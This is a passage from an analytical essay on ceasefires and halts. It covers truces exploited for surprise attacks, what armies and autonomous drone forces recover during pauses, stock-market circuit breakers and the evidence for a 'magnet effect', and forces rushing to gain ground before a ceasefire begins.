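But Sadat planned to seize only a strip of the Sinai about ten kilometres deep, within the cover of his air defences, and to make the superpowers press Israel to negotiate. His troops took most of that strip in less than 18 hours, and Egypt later recovered the whole peninsula through a peace treaty. A halt would be more useful to an aggressor like Sadat than to one that hoped to overrun a country, because an aggressor with limited aims could take what it wanted before the defence recovered and then offer to stop.

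### The Gaza ceasefire, March 2025

Israel's air strikes on Gaza on 18 March 2025 broke a ceasefire with Hamas that had begun in January. The ceasefire's first phase had expired at the start of March without agreement on a second, so neither side had much reason to think the truce was secure. Israel also controlled the air and could have bombed Gaza on any other day.

The truce helped the attack only if it changed what the attacker could hit. Commanders might have become easier to find because they came out of tunnels, returned to their families or used their phones more freely. The number of people killed cannot establish whether this happened, because a sudden heavy bombardment of a crowded territory will kill many people whether or not they have relaxed. A halt could expose an autonomous force in a similar way if its drones had to land, because an enemy that kept watching would learn where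 they were based.

### Would machines be caught out in the same way?

A rule that grounds drones has the same effect as sending soldiers on leave, and it may be more thorough, because a halt written into software would stop every weapon it covers at once. Even in the Mekong Delta, a quarter of the South Vietnamese troops did not go on leave, and American units elsewhere were on full alert. Hanoi had to guess how many soldiers would be away, whereas a state that had signed a treaty on halts would know exactly which of its opponent's weapons had to stop. It could also time its attack better, since drones that share a clock would not attack a day early by mistake, as some of Hanoi's units did. Hanoi had told its commanders the date only about three days in advance, for secrecy, and by the time it discovered the confusion over calendars, many units had switched off their radios.

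Machines would also recover from a pause much faster. The 14 hours between the end of the Tet truce and the main assault would be more than enough for drones that take a minute to restart. Like the American units that were already in place, they would need only an order. But someone would still have to give that order, unless the software could cancel a halt by itself. In 1973, Israel had ten hours of warning, and half of that time passed before mobilisation began. The people who arm, repair and launch drones also take holidays, and without anyone to reload it, a force could fire one salvo at most.

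Inattention looks easier to fix, because sensors do not get tired or distracted by holidays, and Brown, Gould and Hamilton would keep them running during a halt. In 1968 and 1973, however, the main problem was that the defenders misjudged the preparations they saw. Allied troops captured Communist plans, and Israeli analysts counted 1,350 Egyptian tanks and 2,000 artillery pieces in photographs on the eve of the 1973 war, according to The Forward. A defence-preserving halt would let a force keep watching, but its commanders could still explain away what they saw.

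The software's designers could build in the belief that no attack is coming. They would have to decide how much evidence of an attack would cancel a halt, and their choice would depend on how likely they thought a breach was. If they set the threshold too low, a stray shot would end the halt. Cosmas shows that American forces reported 288 violations, 103 of them major, during the Christmas and New Year truces that preceded Tet, yet the allies let both truces continue to their scheduled end. A program that cancelled a halt at the first violation would have ended both truces, but one that tolerated as much as the allies did would give a real attacker time to fire its first salvo.

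The Israeli analysts' theory worked much like a rule in a computer program. If Egypt lacked certain aircraft and missiles, they rated the risk of war as low. Marwan's warning finally led Israel's leaders to act despite the theory. A program with the same rule would keep applying it until someone changed it, unless its designers had foreseen such a warning.

### The truces that nobody remembers

The attacks at Tet and on Yom Kippur are well known. Few people remember that the same armies that fought at Tet had observed truces at Christmas 1967 and New Year 1968, in the five weeks before it, without a major offensive. A collection of well-known cases will therefore greatly overstate how often truces are betrayed. Suppose that a long war contains 100 truces and that one side uses five of them to launch a major attack. If historians write about four of those five but only one of the 95 quiet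 ones, a reader will conclude that 80 per cent of truces end in betrayal, when the true figure is 5 per cent.

Cases of surprise attack are also misleading because attackers choose the date. A government that waits for a holiday has probably also rehearsed the attack, hidden its preparations and gathered a superior force. Egypt had been practising for its canal crossing since late 1972. An attack prepared that carefully might have succeeded on any day with the right tides, so comparing it with a hasty attack on an ordinary day would attribute the effect of the planning to the holiday. The record also leaves out holidays when the defender stayed alert and the enemy called off its attack, because there was no battle to study.

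Hindsight distorts the record of warnings in the same way. According to the CIA report, the interagency team that investigated Tet was sure that the files contained reports forecasting many of the attacks, and equally sure that they contained similar reports about other attacks. The team compared the problem to crying wolf. The accurate warnings stand out now because everyone knows which attacks took place, but an analyst in January 1968 had to pick them out from the rest.

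To find out how often pauses lead to attacks, a researcher would have to start from a list of truces and holidays, including the uneventful ones, rather than a list of famous attacks. The researcher would also have to compare the results of attacks of similar size and preparation on holidays and on ordinary days to tell whether the pause helped. A simple count could still show whether attackers seem to prefer holidays, for example if holidays made up 3 per cent of the days in a set of wars but 10 per cent of the surprise attacks fell on them. It would not show whether those attacks were more likely to succeed.

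## Who gains strength while fighting is stopped?

An army can benefit from a pause without breaking it. During the pause, soldiers sleep, mechanics repair vehicles, trucks bring ammunition and engineers dig new positions. Commanders move their units and study what they have learned about the enemy. Both sides usually do this, so the side that does it faster and has more to restore gains more.

Suppose one side has 100 working drones, and the other has 60 working drones and 50 damaged ones that it can repair at six an hour. If the first side has nothing to repair, the second catches up in just under seven hours. In a five-minute halt, it could not repair even one. If only 20 of its damaged drones were repairable, it would not catch up however long the halt lasted.

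A small recovery during a pause can greatly reduce a force's losses in missile combat. In the earlier salvo example, ten defenders lost five units to a salvo of 30 accurate shots. If they had used a pause to return two more units to service, they could have stopped all 30 shots and lost none.

### Do ceasefires prolong wars?

In *Give War a Chance*, the strategist Edward Luttwak (1999) argues that wars lead to peace when one side wins or both are exhausted, and that ceasefires imposed by outsiders prevent either outcome. The armies use the pause to recover and rearm, so the next round is longer and more intense. In his view, the Arab-Israeli war of 1948–49 might have ended within weeks if the UN Security Council had not ordered two ceasefires. He says the armies in Croatia and Bosnia used each pause in the 1990s to recruit, train and equip more troops. The weaker side also has less reason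 to make concessions if a ceasefire protects it from defeat.

Nobody can check how the 1948 war would have gone without the ceasefires. Outsiders are also more likely to step in when a war is already hard to end, so a long war with many ceasefires is weak evidence that the ceasefires prolonged it. In Bosnia, the war had not resumed 30 years after the Dayton accords of 1995, although Luttwak wrote that the accords had suspended combat only momentarily.

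Critics also pointed to Sudan, Kashmir, Sri Lanka and Angola, where decades of fighting had not brought peace. He conceded these exceptions, and replied that war brings peace only by destroying the material and moral resources needed to continue it. This may never happen if an ally keeps sending weapons.

His argument applies better to ceasefires lasting weeks than to an automatic halt lasting minutes, which gives an exhausted army little time to recover. He also made an exception for the Cold War. Ceasefires prolonged small wars then too, but he thought this was a lesser evil than risking a nuclear war. Proponents of automatic halts could defend them on the same grounds if the halts do prevent larger wars.

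### Asking for a pause in bad faith

A government may agree to a ceasefire with no intention of making peace. It may want time to rearm, relief from a battle it is losing, or approval from foreign governments. Writers on mediation call these motives devious. Smith's *Stopping Wars* catalogues the obstacles that make some wars hard to stop even when both sides want to, and a devious motive adds the possibility that one side doesn't. A chapter in a volume edited by Newman and Richmond links "devious objectives" to spoiling, or undermining a peace process. *The Russian Way of Ceasefires* (Akimenko and Giles, 2026) warns that Russia's ceasefires are traps for Europe.

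What an army does during a pause reveals little about its government's motives, because a government that sincerely wants peace but fears another attack will also rearm. An automatic halt gives both sides fewer chances to act in bad faith, since neither has to ask for it. But a side could still provoke a halt or find reasons to delay the restart.

### What Iran recovered in 2026

The ceasefire that began on 8 April 2026 between Iran and its opponents, the United States and Israel, shows how unevenly two sides can recover. In the 39-day campaign before it, American and Israeli aircraft had bombed the entrances to Iran's underground missile bases, burying many of them. Iran dug them out with bulldozers and dump trucks. Seven weeks into the truce, CNN concluded from satellite images that Iran had cleared 50 of the 69 entrances struck at 18 bases, according to GDN Online, a Bahraini news site.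 Iran had begun digging while the bombing continued, so the truce does not account for all 50, but the work sped up considerably once the bombing stopped.

The United States needed longer to replace its losses. It had used about half of its Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles, according to *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. PBS's *U.S. will need years to replenish stockpiles of advanced weapons* (2026) reports that contractors need at least three years to replace them. If deliveries were spread evenly over three years, an eight-week truce would restore about 5 per cent of the interceptors fired. These figures leave out rest and repairs, which may have helped American forces more.

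Estimates of Iran's missile stock are much less certain than the count of tunnel entrances. According to South China Morning Post's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026), intelligence agencies thought Iran had about 60 per cent of its pre-war missiles available in March and about three-quarters of its pre-war munitions by June. The two figures may not count the same weapons, and the second includes missiles that Russia had probably supplied. President Donald Trump said in June that Iran had only 21 or 22 per cent of its missiles left, but his government was fighting the war and had an interest in a low figure. The intelligence came from Western governments, so it was not fully independent either.

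Iran had at least 1,700 ballistic missiles in November and was producing about 50 a month, half the pre-war rate, according to a Western assessment reported in Israel National News' *Iran still has 1,700 ballistic missiles, produces 50 monthly*. At that rate, its factories would have added only about 100 missiles in eight weeks, so clearing the tunnels probably helped Iran more during the truce than manufacturing did. Sam Lair, a researcher on Iran's missiles quoted in L'Orient Today's *Iran has cleared most tunnel entrances at its missile facilities*, similarly said that Iran could keep firing without new production as long as it had launchers and crews.

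The published figures for Iran's missile stock are hard to reconcile. Simone Ledeen, a former US defence official, said that 1,500 missiles would be more than half of the pre-war stock, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*, which implies a stock of fewer than 3,000. But Iran fired more than 1,850 missiles before the truce, which would have left it with less than 40 per cent even if the bombing had destroyed none. To reach three-quarters of its pre-war stock by June, it would have needed to add about 1,000 missiles in eight weeks. The estimates probably cover different weapons or are based on different guesses about the pre-war stock. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told the Wall Street Journal that confidence in such estimates can be extremely low even with all the classified information.

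Despite what it had recovered, Iran launched weapons at a lower rate when fighting resumed than it had before the ceasefire, according to CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. It may have been saving missiles or short of launchers, since the United States and Israel estimated that they had destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's launchers in the first month of the war. Meanwhile, American stocks fell further, to fewer than 1,000 Patriot and about 250 THAAD interceptors.

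### Lebanon and Gaza

There is less independent evidence about Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed group in Lebanon. Lebanese security sources told Reuters that Hezbollah had used a lull from June 2026 to obtain explosives and build drones, according to The Times of Israel's *Hezbollah rearming for possible renewed conflict with Israel, Lebanese sources say*. They said it had also received tens of millions of dollars from Iran but was not yet fully prepared for war. In October, another Lebanese security source called such claims deliberately exaggerated and said Hezbollah was only fortifying defensive positions, according to Naharnet's *Hezbollah rebuilding defensive, not offensive, capabilities* (2026). Neither account includes a weapons count that outsiders could check.

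The figures for Hamas during the Gaza ceasefire that began in October 2025 come from Israel. The Israeli army believes that Hamas has 30,000 to 40,000 operatives (The Times of Israel, *Israel tells US Hamas doesn't plan to disarm*), while a report on Israeli television put the number at 25,000 to 30,000 (Isaacson, 2026, *Hamas is rebuilding its terror army, report says*). The army's range matches its figure for Hamas before the attack of October 2023, which would mean that Hamas has recruited as many fighters as it lost. But Israeli officials also say that Hamas lacks the strength to repeat that attack on the same scale (Eichner and Ben Kimon, 2026, *What's behind Hamas's threat, and can it strike Israel?*), and the recruits may be less useful than the fighters they replaced.

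Israel also gained from this ceasefire. By May 2026 it had expanded the area it controlled from 53 to 59 per cent of Gaza and killed more than 100 Hamas operatives within a few weeks, according to Israeli reports summarised in *El ejército israelí advierte que Hamás se está reorganizando* by CCIU, a Uruguayan Jewish organisation. Rearming can benefit the stronger side too, and a ceasefire during which one army keeps advancing is weak evidence of what happens when both sides stop.

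### What machines could do during a halt

The table below is inference from what drones, batteries and software generally need.

| Length of halt | What a force could do | What would slow it down | What an opponent could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Assign new targets, combine sensor data, move drones | Low batteries, or a ban on movement | Movement, but not the new targets |
| Hours | Recharge drones, reload launchers, swap broken parts | Too few crews, chargers or spare weapons nearby | Crews and vehicles, if they work in the open |
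| Days | Update software from combat data, bring in replacements | Testing, computing power and transport | Convoys, but probably not the update |

A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in five minutes, which may be enough to get behind an air-defence battery. Choosing new targets takes even less time. If both sides know when the halt will end, each can prepare its drones to attack together at that moment, when they might otherwise have attacked one by one.

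In a pause of a few hours, the side that has fired more of its weapons may gain more, because it has more launchers to reload. A missile ship or drone battery that fired everything in its first salvo would be harmless if the fighting continued, but a halt would give it time to reload, provided it had the people and supplies to do so.

During a pause of several days, an autonomous force could learn from its mistakes faster than a human army. Suppose one side's drones keep attacking cheap decoys. Its engineers could collect the recordings, retrain the program that recognises targets, and install the new version on every drone overnight. Teaching the same lesson to thousands of soldiers might take weeks. The side that lost the first exchange may have more to learn from it, though destroyed drones can provide only the data they transmitted before they were hit.

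Human forces adapt too. After the fighting with Iran resumed, officials said Iran had better information about its targets and was combining missiles and drones more effectively, according to NDTV's *Trump Claimed US 'Destroyed' Iran's Weapons. It Still Has 2,500 Missiles*. Public reports do not show how much of this Iran worked out during the truce and how much it learned by fighting. A hurried software update could also make a force worse. A fix for the decoy problem may cause the drones to mistake something else for a target, and engineers would have little time to discover the new error before the halt ended.

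### Limiting what each side does

A halt could restrict movement and resupply as well as shooting. Ceasefire agreements already impose similar limits when they withdraw heavy weapons, create demilitarised zones or draw lines of control, as the Carnegie Endowment (2016), an American research institute, explains. But these limits may favour one side. A freeze on movement helps the force already in the better position. A ban on clearing tunnels would have greatly hindered Iran in April 2026 but would not have slowed American missile production. A freeze on movement also has to let drones land, since most cannot stay in the air for long.

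Satellites make it possible to check some of these limits. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Satellite Images Reveal New Construction Near Iran Missile Sites* (2026) reports that in November 2026 analysts could see digging and new buildings near two Iranian missile sites. They could not necessarily see what the construction was for. i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026) reports that images of another underground site showed rapid work but did not establish its purpose. A short halt might also end before a satellite passed overhead, so the two sides would need drones or ground sensors to watch each other.

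Software updates are much harder to see than truck convoys, which occupy a road for hours. A force can send an update over its normal radio link or carry it into a hangar on a memory stick. An updated drone looks the same and may behave no differently until the next battle. An opponent might notice a burst of encrypted data, but a force that keeps its sensors running during a halt will be sending a lot of data anyway.

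A partial check might work without showing the code to foreign inspectors. Engineers can reduce a program to a short digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the program. Each side could share its fingerprints at the start and end of a halt. But each would have to trust the device that produced the other's fingerprints, and either could prepare an update during the halt and install it right after it ends. A ban on updates would also stop engineers from fixing the fault that caused the halt. If a program has mistaken sunlight for a rocket motor, correcting it before the drones restart makes both sides safer.

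The easiest limit to enforce is the length of the halt, because five minutes is too short to recharge a swarm or retrain its software, even if no one is monitoring. But this works only if the halt ends on time. If both governments must agree before fighting resumes, the one whose forces are recovering faster has a reason to prolong the talks.

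## Do traders rush when a market halt is near?

People who expect a halt to stop them from acting have a reason to act early, and if enough of them do, they may trigger the halt themselves. Stock markets are a good place to test this, because exchanges have halted trading thousands of times and record every trade in the minutes beforehand. Economists have searched these records for a hypothesized magnet effect, in which prices move faster towards a trading limit because traders fear they will soon be unable to trade.

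Exchanges stop trading in several ways. A daily price limit prevents a share from trading more than a set percentage above or below its previous closing price. People may still trade at the limit price, but volume there quickly dries up, according to *An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect* (Du, Liu and Rhee, 2005). A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in every share when an index falls by a set amount. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes when it falls 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day when it falls 20 per cent, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. European exchanges also use volatility interruptions, which briefly pause trading in a single share after a sharp price move.

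### Why fear of a halt might cause one

The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published the first formal model of the magnet effect in 1994. A trader with a lot to sell usually sells in stages, because selling everything at once drives down the price. But if a halt might begin before the later stages, the trader may accept a worse price now to be sure of selling.

Suppose a share has fallen 8.5 per cent from its previous close and its daily limit is a 10 per cent fall. Ten funds each want to sell 2,000 shares. Every 1,000 shares sold lowers the price by 0.1 percentage points, but the price recovers within the hour as buyers arrive. If the funds sell half their shares now and half in an hour, the price falls to 9.5 per cent below the previous close each time and never reaches the limit. If they all try to sell everything now, the price hits the limit after 15,000 shares, and the funds are left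 with 5,000 unsold.

If one of these funds expects the other nine to sell at once, it should also expect the price to hit the limit, so it should sell at once too, even if it isn't panicking. If it expects the others to wait, it can wait as well.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result in a different way. In their model, investors disagree about a share's prospects and keep adjusting how much of it they hold. They cannot adjust during a halt, whatever the news, so they want to hold less when one begins. The price then has to fall until somebody is willing to buy the shares they are selling.

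A simplified example shows why this makes prices more volatile near the threshold. Suppose a share is worth 100 while the market is open, but investors would pay 4 less if they were certain a halt was about to begin. When they see a 10 per cent chance of a halt, the price is 100 − 0.4, or 99.6. Bad news then lowers the open-market value to 99 and raises the chance of a halt to 60 per cent. The price falls by 3, to 99 − 2.4, or 96.6. Far from the threshold, the same news would hardly change the chance of a halt, and the price would fall by about 1.

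Good news has the opposite effect, so prices swing more widely in both directions. In the full model, however, large falls become more likely than equally large rises, and the market becomes more likely to hit the breaker as prices approach it.

In the model, a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on which of two kinds of trading matters more. A halt hurts investors when it blocks trades that share risk, as when a pension fund sells shares to someone who can better afford a loss. It also blocks trades based on mistaken beliefs, which protects investors from some of their own bets. In an earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), investors traded only to share risk, and the breaker left them worse off.

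Traders may also rush to sell when there is no circuit breaker. *Circuit breakers and market runs* describes a model in which some investors sell early to get ahead of others who may need cash later. A halt during such a rush would help, but a regulator may be unable to tell the rush from ordinary selling.

### Evidence that prices speed up

According to Du and colleagues, David Cho and co-authors found in 2003 that share prices in Taiwan accelerated towards their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence that they accelerated towards the lower limit.

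Du and colleagues examined orders as well as prices. They followed 385 Korean shares from September 1998 to March 1999 and identified 3,460 occasions when a share hit its daily limit. In the half hour before a hit, returns, volatility and trading volume accelerated. Investors also placed more orders, and a higher proportion were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available. Many investors moved existing orders to a less favourable price to trade sooner. These changes in orders are closer to direct evidence of hurry than a fast-moving price, which might just reflect important news.

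Korea widened its limit from 12 to 15 per cent in December 1998, and Du and colleagues found that trading had accelerated more under the narrower limit. This fits the theory, but on the same day the exchange also lengthened its morning session and ended Saturday trading, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

Prices in Shanghai also sped up as they neared their limits, according to *Can Price Limits Help When the Price is Falling*, a study of individual transactions. Trading became more intense overall, but near the lower limit volume was below normal and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. This may be because buyers had withdrawn, so even modest selling moved the price a long way. Prices tended to recover after hitting the lower limit, which suggests they had fallen too far.

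The evidence from Malaysia is weaker. *An investigation of magnet effect via overnight returns* (Sifat, Mohamad and Hamid, 2018) studied 150 shares from 1994 to 2017 and reported a magnet effect throughout. But Malaysian shares could move by 30 per cent before reaching the limit, so they rarely reached it. Only 231 of the study's roughly 4,600 events were full limit hits, and the rest were large moves treated as near equivalents. The study also used daily prices, which cannot show whether anyone hurried in the final minutes.

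Chen and colleagues tested their own model on E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020. They measured how far the market was from the nearest breaker threshold at each moment. Vereckey reports that volatility and trading volume rose as the market got closer, and that volatility rose fastest closest to the threshold. This method has the advantage of including days when the market approached a threshold and turned back. However, volatility tends to rise whenever share prices fall, so the result depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of falling prices from the effect of a nearby threshold.

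In a master's thesis, *The Ex-ante Effects of Circuit Breakers*, Kim (2026) tried to separate them in Korean index futures between 2015 and 2025. After allowing for recent price falls, Kim found that further falls still became more likely as the market neared its breaker. The effect was stronger in futures on KOSDAQ, Korea's less liquid share market, than in those on the main market. Kim also cites a review that found support for a magnet effect in 21 of 33 studies published between 1997 and 2019. However, those studies covered very different kinds of halt, and the count gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones.

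### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5 per cent fall in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The breaker closed the market early on 4 January, its first day, and again on 7 January, when the session lasted only 30 minutes, according to a later draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017). The authorities then abandoned the breaker.

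Many people blamed a magnet effect. An American advisory group wrote in 2016 that there was some evidence that selling intensified near the 7 per cent threshold, as traders tried to get out before the market closed. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) quotes this view but does not share the group's conclusion that the American threshold should therefore be wider.

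Later research only partly supported the idea that traders rush. Jian and co-authors found no significant rise in the volatility of Chinese index futures, or in the general likelihood of a fall, as prices approached the threshold. Sudden price jumps did become more common, according to Kim. A few traders may have rushed, or so few buyers may have remained that ordinary sales caused jumps. Two days of trading cannot show how the same market would have behaved without a breaker.

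### Evidence that trading slows down

Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 volatility interruptions on two major European trading venues and found no magnet effect. Trading gradually slowed as prices approached the trigger, and traders became less aggressive. When a share was falling, its price began to recover before the interruption. The pattern was the same whether high-frequency traders were more or less active.

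Clapham's sample includes limits that the venues disclosed and limits that they kept secret. If fear of a known limit made traders rush, activity should have accelerated more near the disclosed limits, but it slowed near both kinds. Experienced traders might have guessed the secret limits, which would make the comparison less clear. But they would then have had a reason to rush near both kinds, and Clapham found no rush near either.

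The American market-wide breaker tripped on only one day between its introduction in 1988 and March 2020, when it tripped four times in ten days as Covid-19 spread. The MWCB Working Group, which consisted of exchange representatives advised by large trading and investment firms, found no evidence of a magnet effect at the 7 or 13 per cent thresholds. It drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent threshold, which the market did not approach.

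The group based this finding mainly on what happened after trading resumed. On each of the four days, the S&P 500 fell further, to lows between 8 and 12.2 per cent below the previous close. The group took this to mean that prices were falling towards whatever level the market would settle on, rather than towards 7 per cent in particular. But traders could have rushed to sell before the halt and still had good reasons to sell afterwards.

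There was also very little trading to study before three of the four halts.

| Date in March 2020 | Trading time before the halt | Lowest point that day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 8.0 per cent down |
| 12 March | 5 minutes 44 seconds | 9.6 per cent down |
| 16 March | 1 second | 12.2 per cent down |
| 18 March | Nearly three and a half hours | 9.8 per cent down |

On the first three days, bad news had arrived overnight and share-index futures had already fallen to their own 5 per cent limit before the stock market opened. On 16 March, traders had almost no time to rush towards the 7 per cent threshold. The market approached it gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours. The index also fell by 6.1 per cent on 11 March, then rose again without reaching the threshold, which is weak evidence against a strong magnet effect.

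*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study by the World Federation of Exchanges, found from detailed records of trades and quotes that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March halts. According to Global Trading, the study's sample consisted of companies just inside and just outside the S&P 500, so it may not represent the largest shares. The federation is the exchanges' trade body, so it has an interest in showing that breakers work. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model of how breakers raise volatility, saw no obvious signs of market dysfunction as the index neared a 7 per cent fall. Chen told Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without the halts, so he doubted both the need for them and the damage they did.

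Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, reached a different conclusion about the same month. In nine circuit-breaker events across six countries, they found that prices accelerated substantially before the halts and that traders behaved more alike. They reproduced both patterns in an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simple traders follow set rules and respond to one another. The simulation shows that a limit could produce these patterns, but other causes might too.

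In most of the nine events, however, trading volume fell before the halt. A rush to sell should have raised volume, unless buyers were disappearing even faster. Du and colleagues had argued that a magnet effect without rising volume should count as very small, because few traders are responding to the limit. By that standard, Dong and colleagues found little evidence of a rush. A price can fall faster because sellers hurry or because buyers step back, and researchers can't distinguish the two from prices alone.

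Circuit breakers may also calm a market after a rush. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them* found that volatility rose immediately after the March halts ended, but that investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. For a halt to help overall, its benefits afterward would have to outweigh the harm from any rush beforehand, and it is hard to measure both in the same study.

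### Buying in order to hit the limit

Some traders may want the price to reach the limit. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, analysed account records from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, where most shares could rise or fall by no more than 10 per cent a day. They separated institutions from individuals and divided the individuals into five groups by the value of their shares. Individuals in the wealthiest group each held shares worth more than 10 million yuan on average.

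On days when a share hit its upper limit, the large investors bought a net 0.69 per cent of the shares available for public trading. The next day they sold 0.51 per cent, about three-quarters of what they had bought. These are large amounts for investors whose average daily turnover was 0.44 per cent. Smaller investors sold on the first day and bought on the second. The large investors profited because the price usually opened higher the morning after a limit hit. It eventually fell back.

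These investors apparently bought to push the price up to the limit, expecting others to pay more the next day, unlike a fund that sells early because it fears a halt. The limit probably helps them by leaving some would-be buyers unsatisfied overnight. Large investors bought much less on days when a share closed 8 or 9 per cent higher and just missed the limit, so they were not simply chasing fast-rising shares. Group figures cannot prove what each investor intended, but Chinese newspapers and some enforcement cases had described the same strategy.

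The researchers also followed 119 shares whose limit the exchange cut from 10 to 5 per cent because the companies were in financial trouble. Large investors began to buy on days when these shares hit 5 per cent and sell the next day, which they had not done on comparable days before the change. Daily gains of more than 4 per cent became more common, although the tighter limit was supposed to prevent big moves. The exchange's announcement might have attracted speculators, but investors could usually predict it two or three months ahead.

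Large investors did not use this strategy at the lower limit. To profit from pushing a price down, they would have had to sell borrowed shares and buy them back more cheaply, which was difficult in China. This may help explain why acceleration was stronger near upper limits in Taiwan and Malaysia. If the magnet effect came only from the fear of being stuck with a falling share, it should be stronger near lower limits.

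### Why the studies disagree

Whether traders rush probably depends heavily on how long they expect to be locked out. A seller loses little by waiting for a brief European interruption to end. In Korea, about two-thirds of the shares that hit their upper limit, and half of those that hit the lower one, were still there when the market closed, so anyone who missed the chance to trade often had to wait until the next day. The E-mini results fit this explanation less well because the first American halt lasts only 15 minutes, although traders might also fear a longer closure if the market keeps falling.

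If a second threshold is close to the first, traders may rush to sell as soon as trading resumes. This seems to have happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when falls in the Dow Jones Industrial Average triggered one halt and then, 24 minutes after trading reopened, a second that closed the market for the rest of the day. According to the Working Group, most observers thought afterwards that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling.

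| Breaker | First threshold | Second threshold | What happened after the first halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 4.5 per cent | About 7 per cent, closing the market for the day | Reached the second threshold |
| China, January 2016 | 5 per cent | 7 per cent, closing the market for the day | Reached the second threshold on both days |
| US, March 2020 | 7 per cent | 13 per cent, for 15 minutes | Never reached the second threshold |

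This pattern fits the magnet effect, but a falling market is also more likely to fall another two percentage points than another six, even if no one fears a halt. Normal price moves are also more likely to reach a low threshold. A 4.5 per cent fall stopped trading in 1997, though the market had fallen at least that much on 11 earlier days since 1945. Hui Chen therefore recommends wider thresholds in markets such as China's, where prices normally move more.

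Traders have less reason to rush if they can trade elsewhere. Most of the older studies of futures markets found no magnet effect, according to Du and colleagues. Futures on Japan's Nikkei share index, for example, traded in both Osaka and Singapore, and researchers in 1998 attributed the lack of an effect to the close links between the two exchanges. A trader who could not sell in one might still be able to sell in the other.

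Who is trading also matters. Subrahmanyam argued in later work that well-informed traders would pull back when a halt became likely, which could help avert it but would leave fewer people to trade with. A study of Taiwan in 2009 found that the magnet effect was stronger when informed traders made up a smaller share of the market. Kim found the same pattern over time in Korea, but it did not hold between the two Korean markets, since KOSDAQ had both more informed trading and a stronger magnet effect. Kim suggests that KOSDAQ's poor liquidity, which makes it harder to find someone to trade with, may have mattered more.

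The choice of method can reverse the result even within a single country. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that price limits calmed trading, whereas the Shanghai transactions study found that prices accelerated.

A magnet effect looks very much like ordinary momentum, the tendency of a moving price to keep moving. Suppose 100 shares fall by 8 per cent on a day when the limit is 10 per cent, and the 30 with the worst news keep falling until they reach it. A researcher who studies only those 30 will see prices accelerating, even if no trader had heard of the limit, because the sample leaves out the 70 shares that didn't reach it.

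Du and colleagues tried to rule this out. They found no similar acceleration in comparable Korean shares that did not hit a limit, or on the American Nasdaq exchange, which had no daily limits. But a share that hits its limit may have had more important news than one that doesn't, and Nasdaq differed from the Korean exchange in many other ways. They also found that when a share closed at its upper limit, it usually opened even higher on the next day that it did not hit a limit. In many of these cases, the limit may have interrupted a rise that would have happened anyway.

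In a 2001 laboratory experiment, Lucy Ackert and co-authors created an artificial market and controlled when a halt threatened. They found that people traded earlier when an interruption was imminent. People also made decisions faster, according to Sifat and colleagues. This is good evidence that the prospect of a halt can make people hurry, but it does not show how much their haste would move prices on a real exchange.

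## Would forces rush to act before an expected halt?

Commanders who expect a ceasefire have the same reason to hurry as investors who expect a trading halt. Ceasefires usually begin hours or days after the two sides agree to them, and some armies' actions in that interval are well documented.

| Ceasefire | Notice | Ground gained | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Front, 11 November 1918 | About six hours | Mons, Stenay and some villages | About 11,000 killed, wounded or missing that day |
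| Lebanon, 14 August 2006 | About 60 hours | Little, and Israel did not complete its offensive | At least 33 Israeli soldiers killed |
| Eastern Ukraine, 15 February 2015 | Two to three days | Debaltseve, but only on 18 February | No separate count for the interval |
| Israel and Iran, 24 June 2025 | Less than seven hours | None, in a war of aircraft and missiles | Four killed in Israel, no full count for Iran |

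These armies fought on for different reasons. Some wanted to seize ground that the ceasefire would let them keep, or to destroy a target while they still could. Others hoped to improve the terms of a deal. Many soldiers attacked only because nobody had changed their orders. Not all of these reasons would apply to an automatic halt.

### Taking ground before the line freezes

On 12 February 2015, negotiators in Minsk agreed on a ceasefire in eastern Ukraine, to begin at midnight on the 15th. Russian-backed forces had almost cut off the railway junction of Debaltseve. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said they had orders to raise the Russian flag over the town by the time the ceasefire began, and similar orders for the port of Mariupol, according to The Interpreter's *Ukraine Live Day 361*.

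They missed the deadline in both places. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine's Rebels Violate Cease-Fire by Shelling Encircled Town* (2015) reported that the shooting stopped along much of the front at midnight, but the rebels announced that the truce did not apply to Debaltseve. The next day, monitors from the OSCE (2015), a European security organisation, found that the ceasefire was largely holding except there and at Horlivka. Ukrainian troops had to abandon Debaltseve on 18 February, according to OSW's *‘Hybrid’ truce in the Donbas* (2015).

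The only evidence for the orders is the Ukrainian government's word. The battle had been going on for weeks, and a Kyiv Post reporter saw fire from both sides, so the deadline may have intensified the fighting but did not start it. Still, the attackers had a lasting reason to want the town, because a ceasefire line can remain in place for years. They also showed that an army willing to ignore a ceasefire has less need to rush before it begins.

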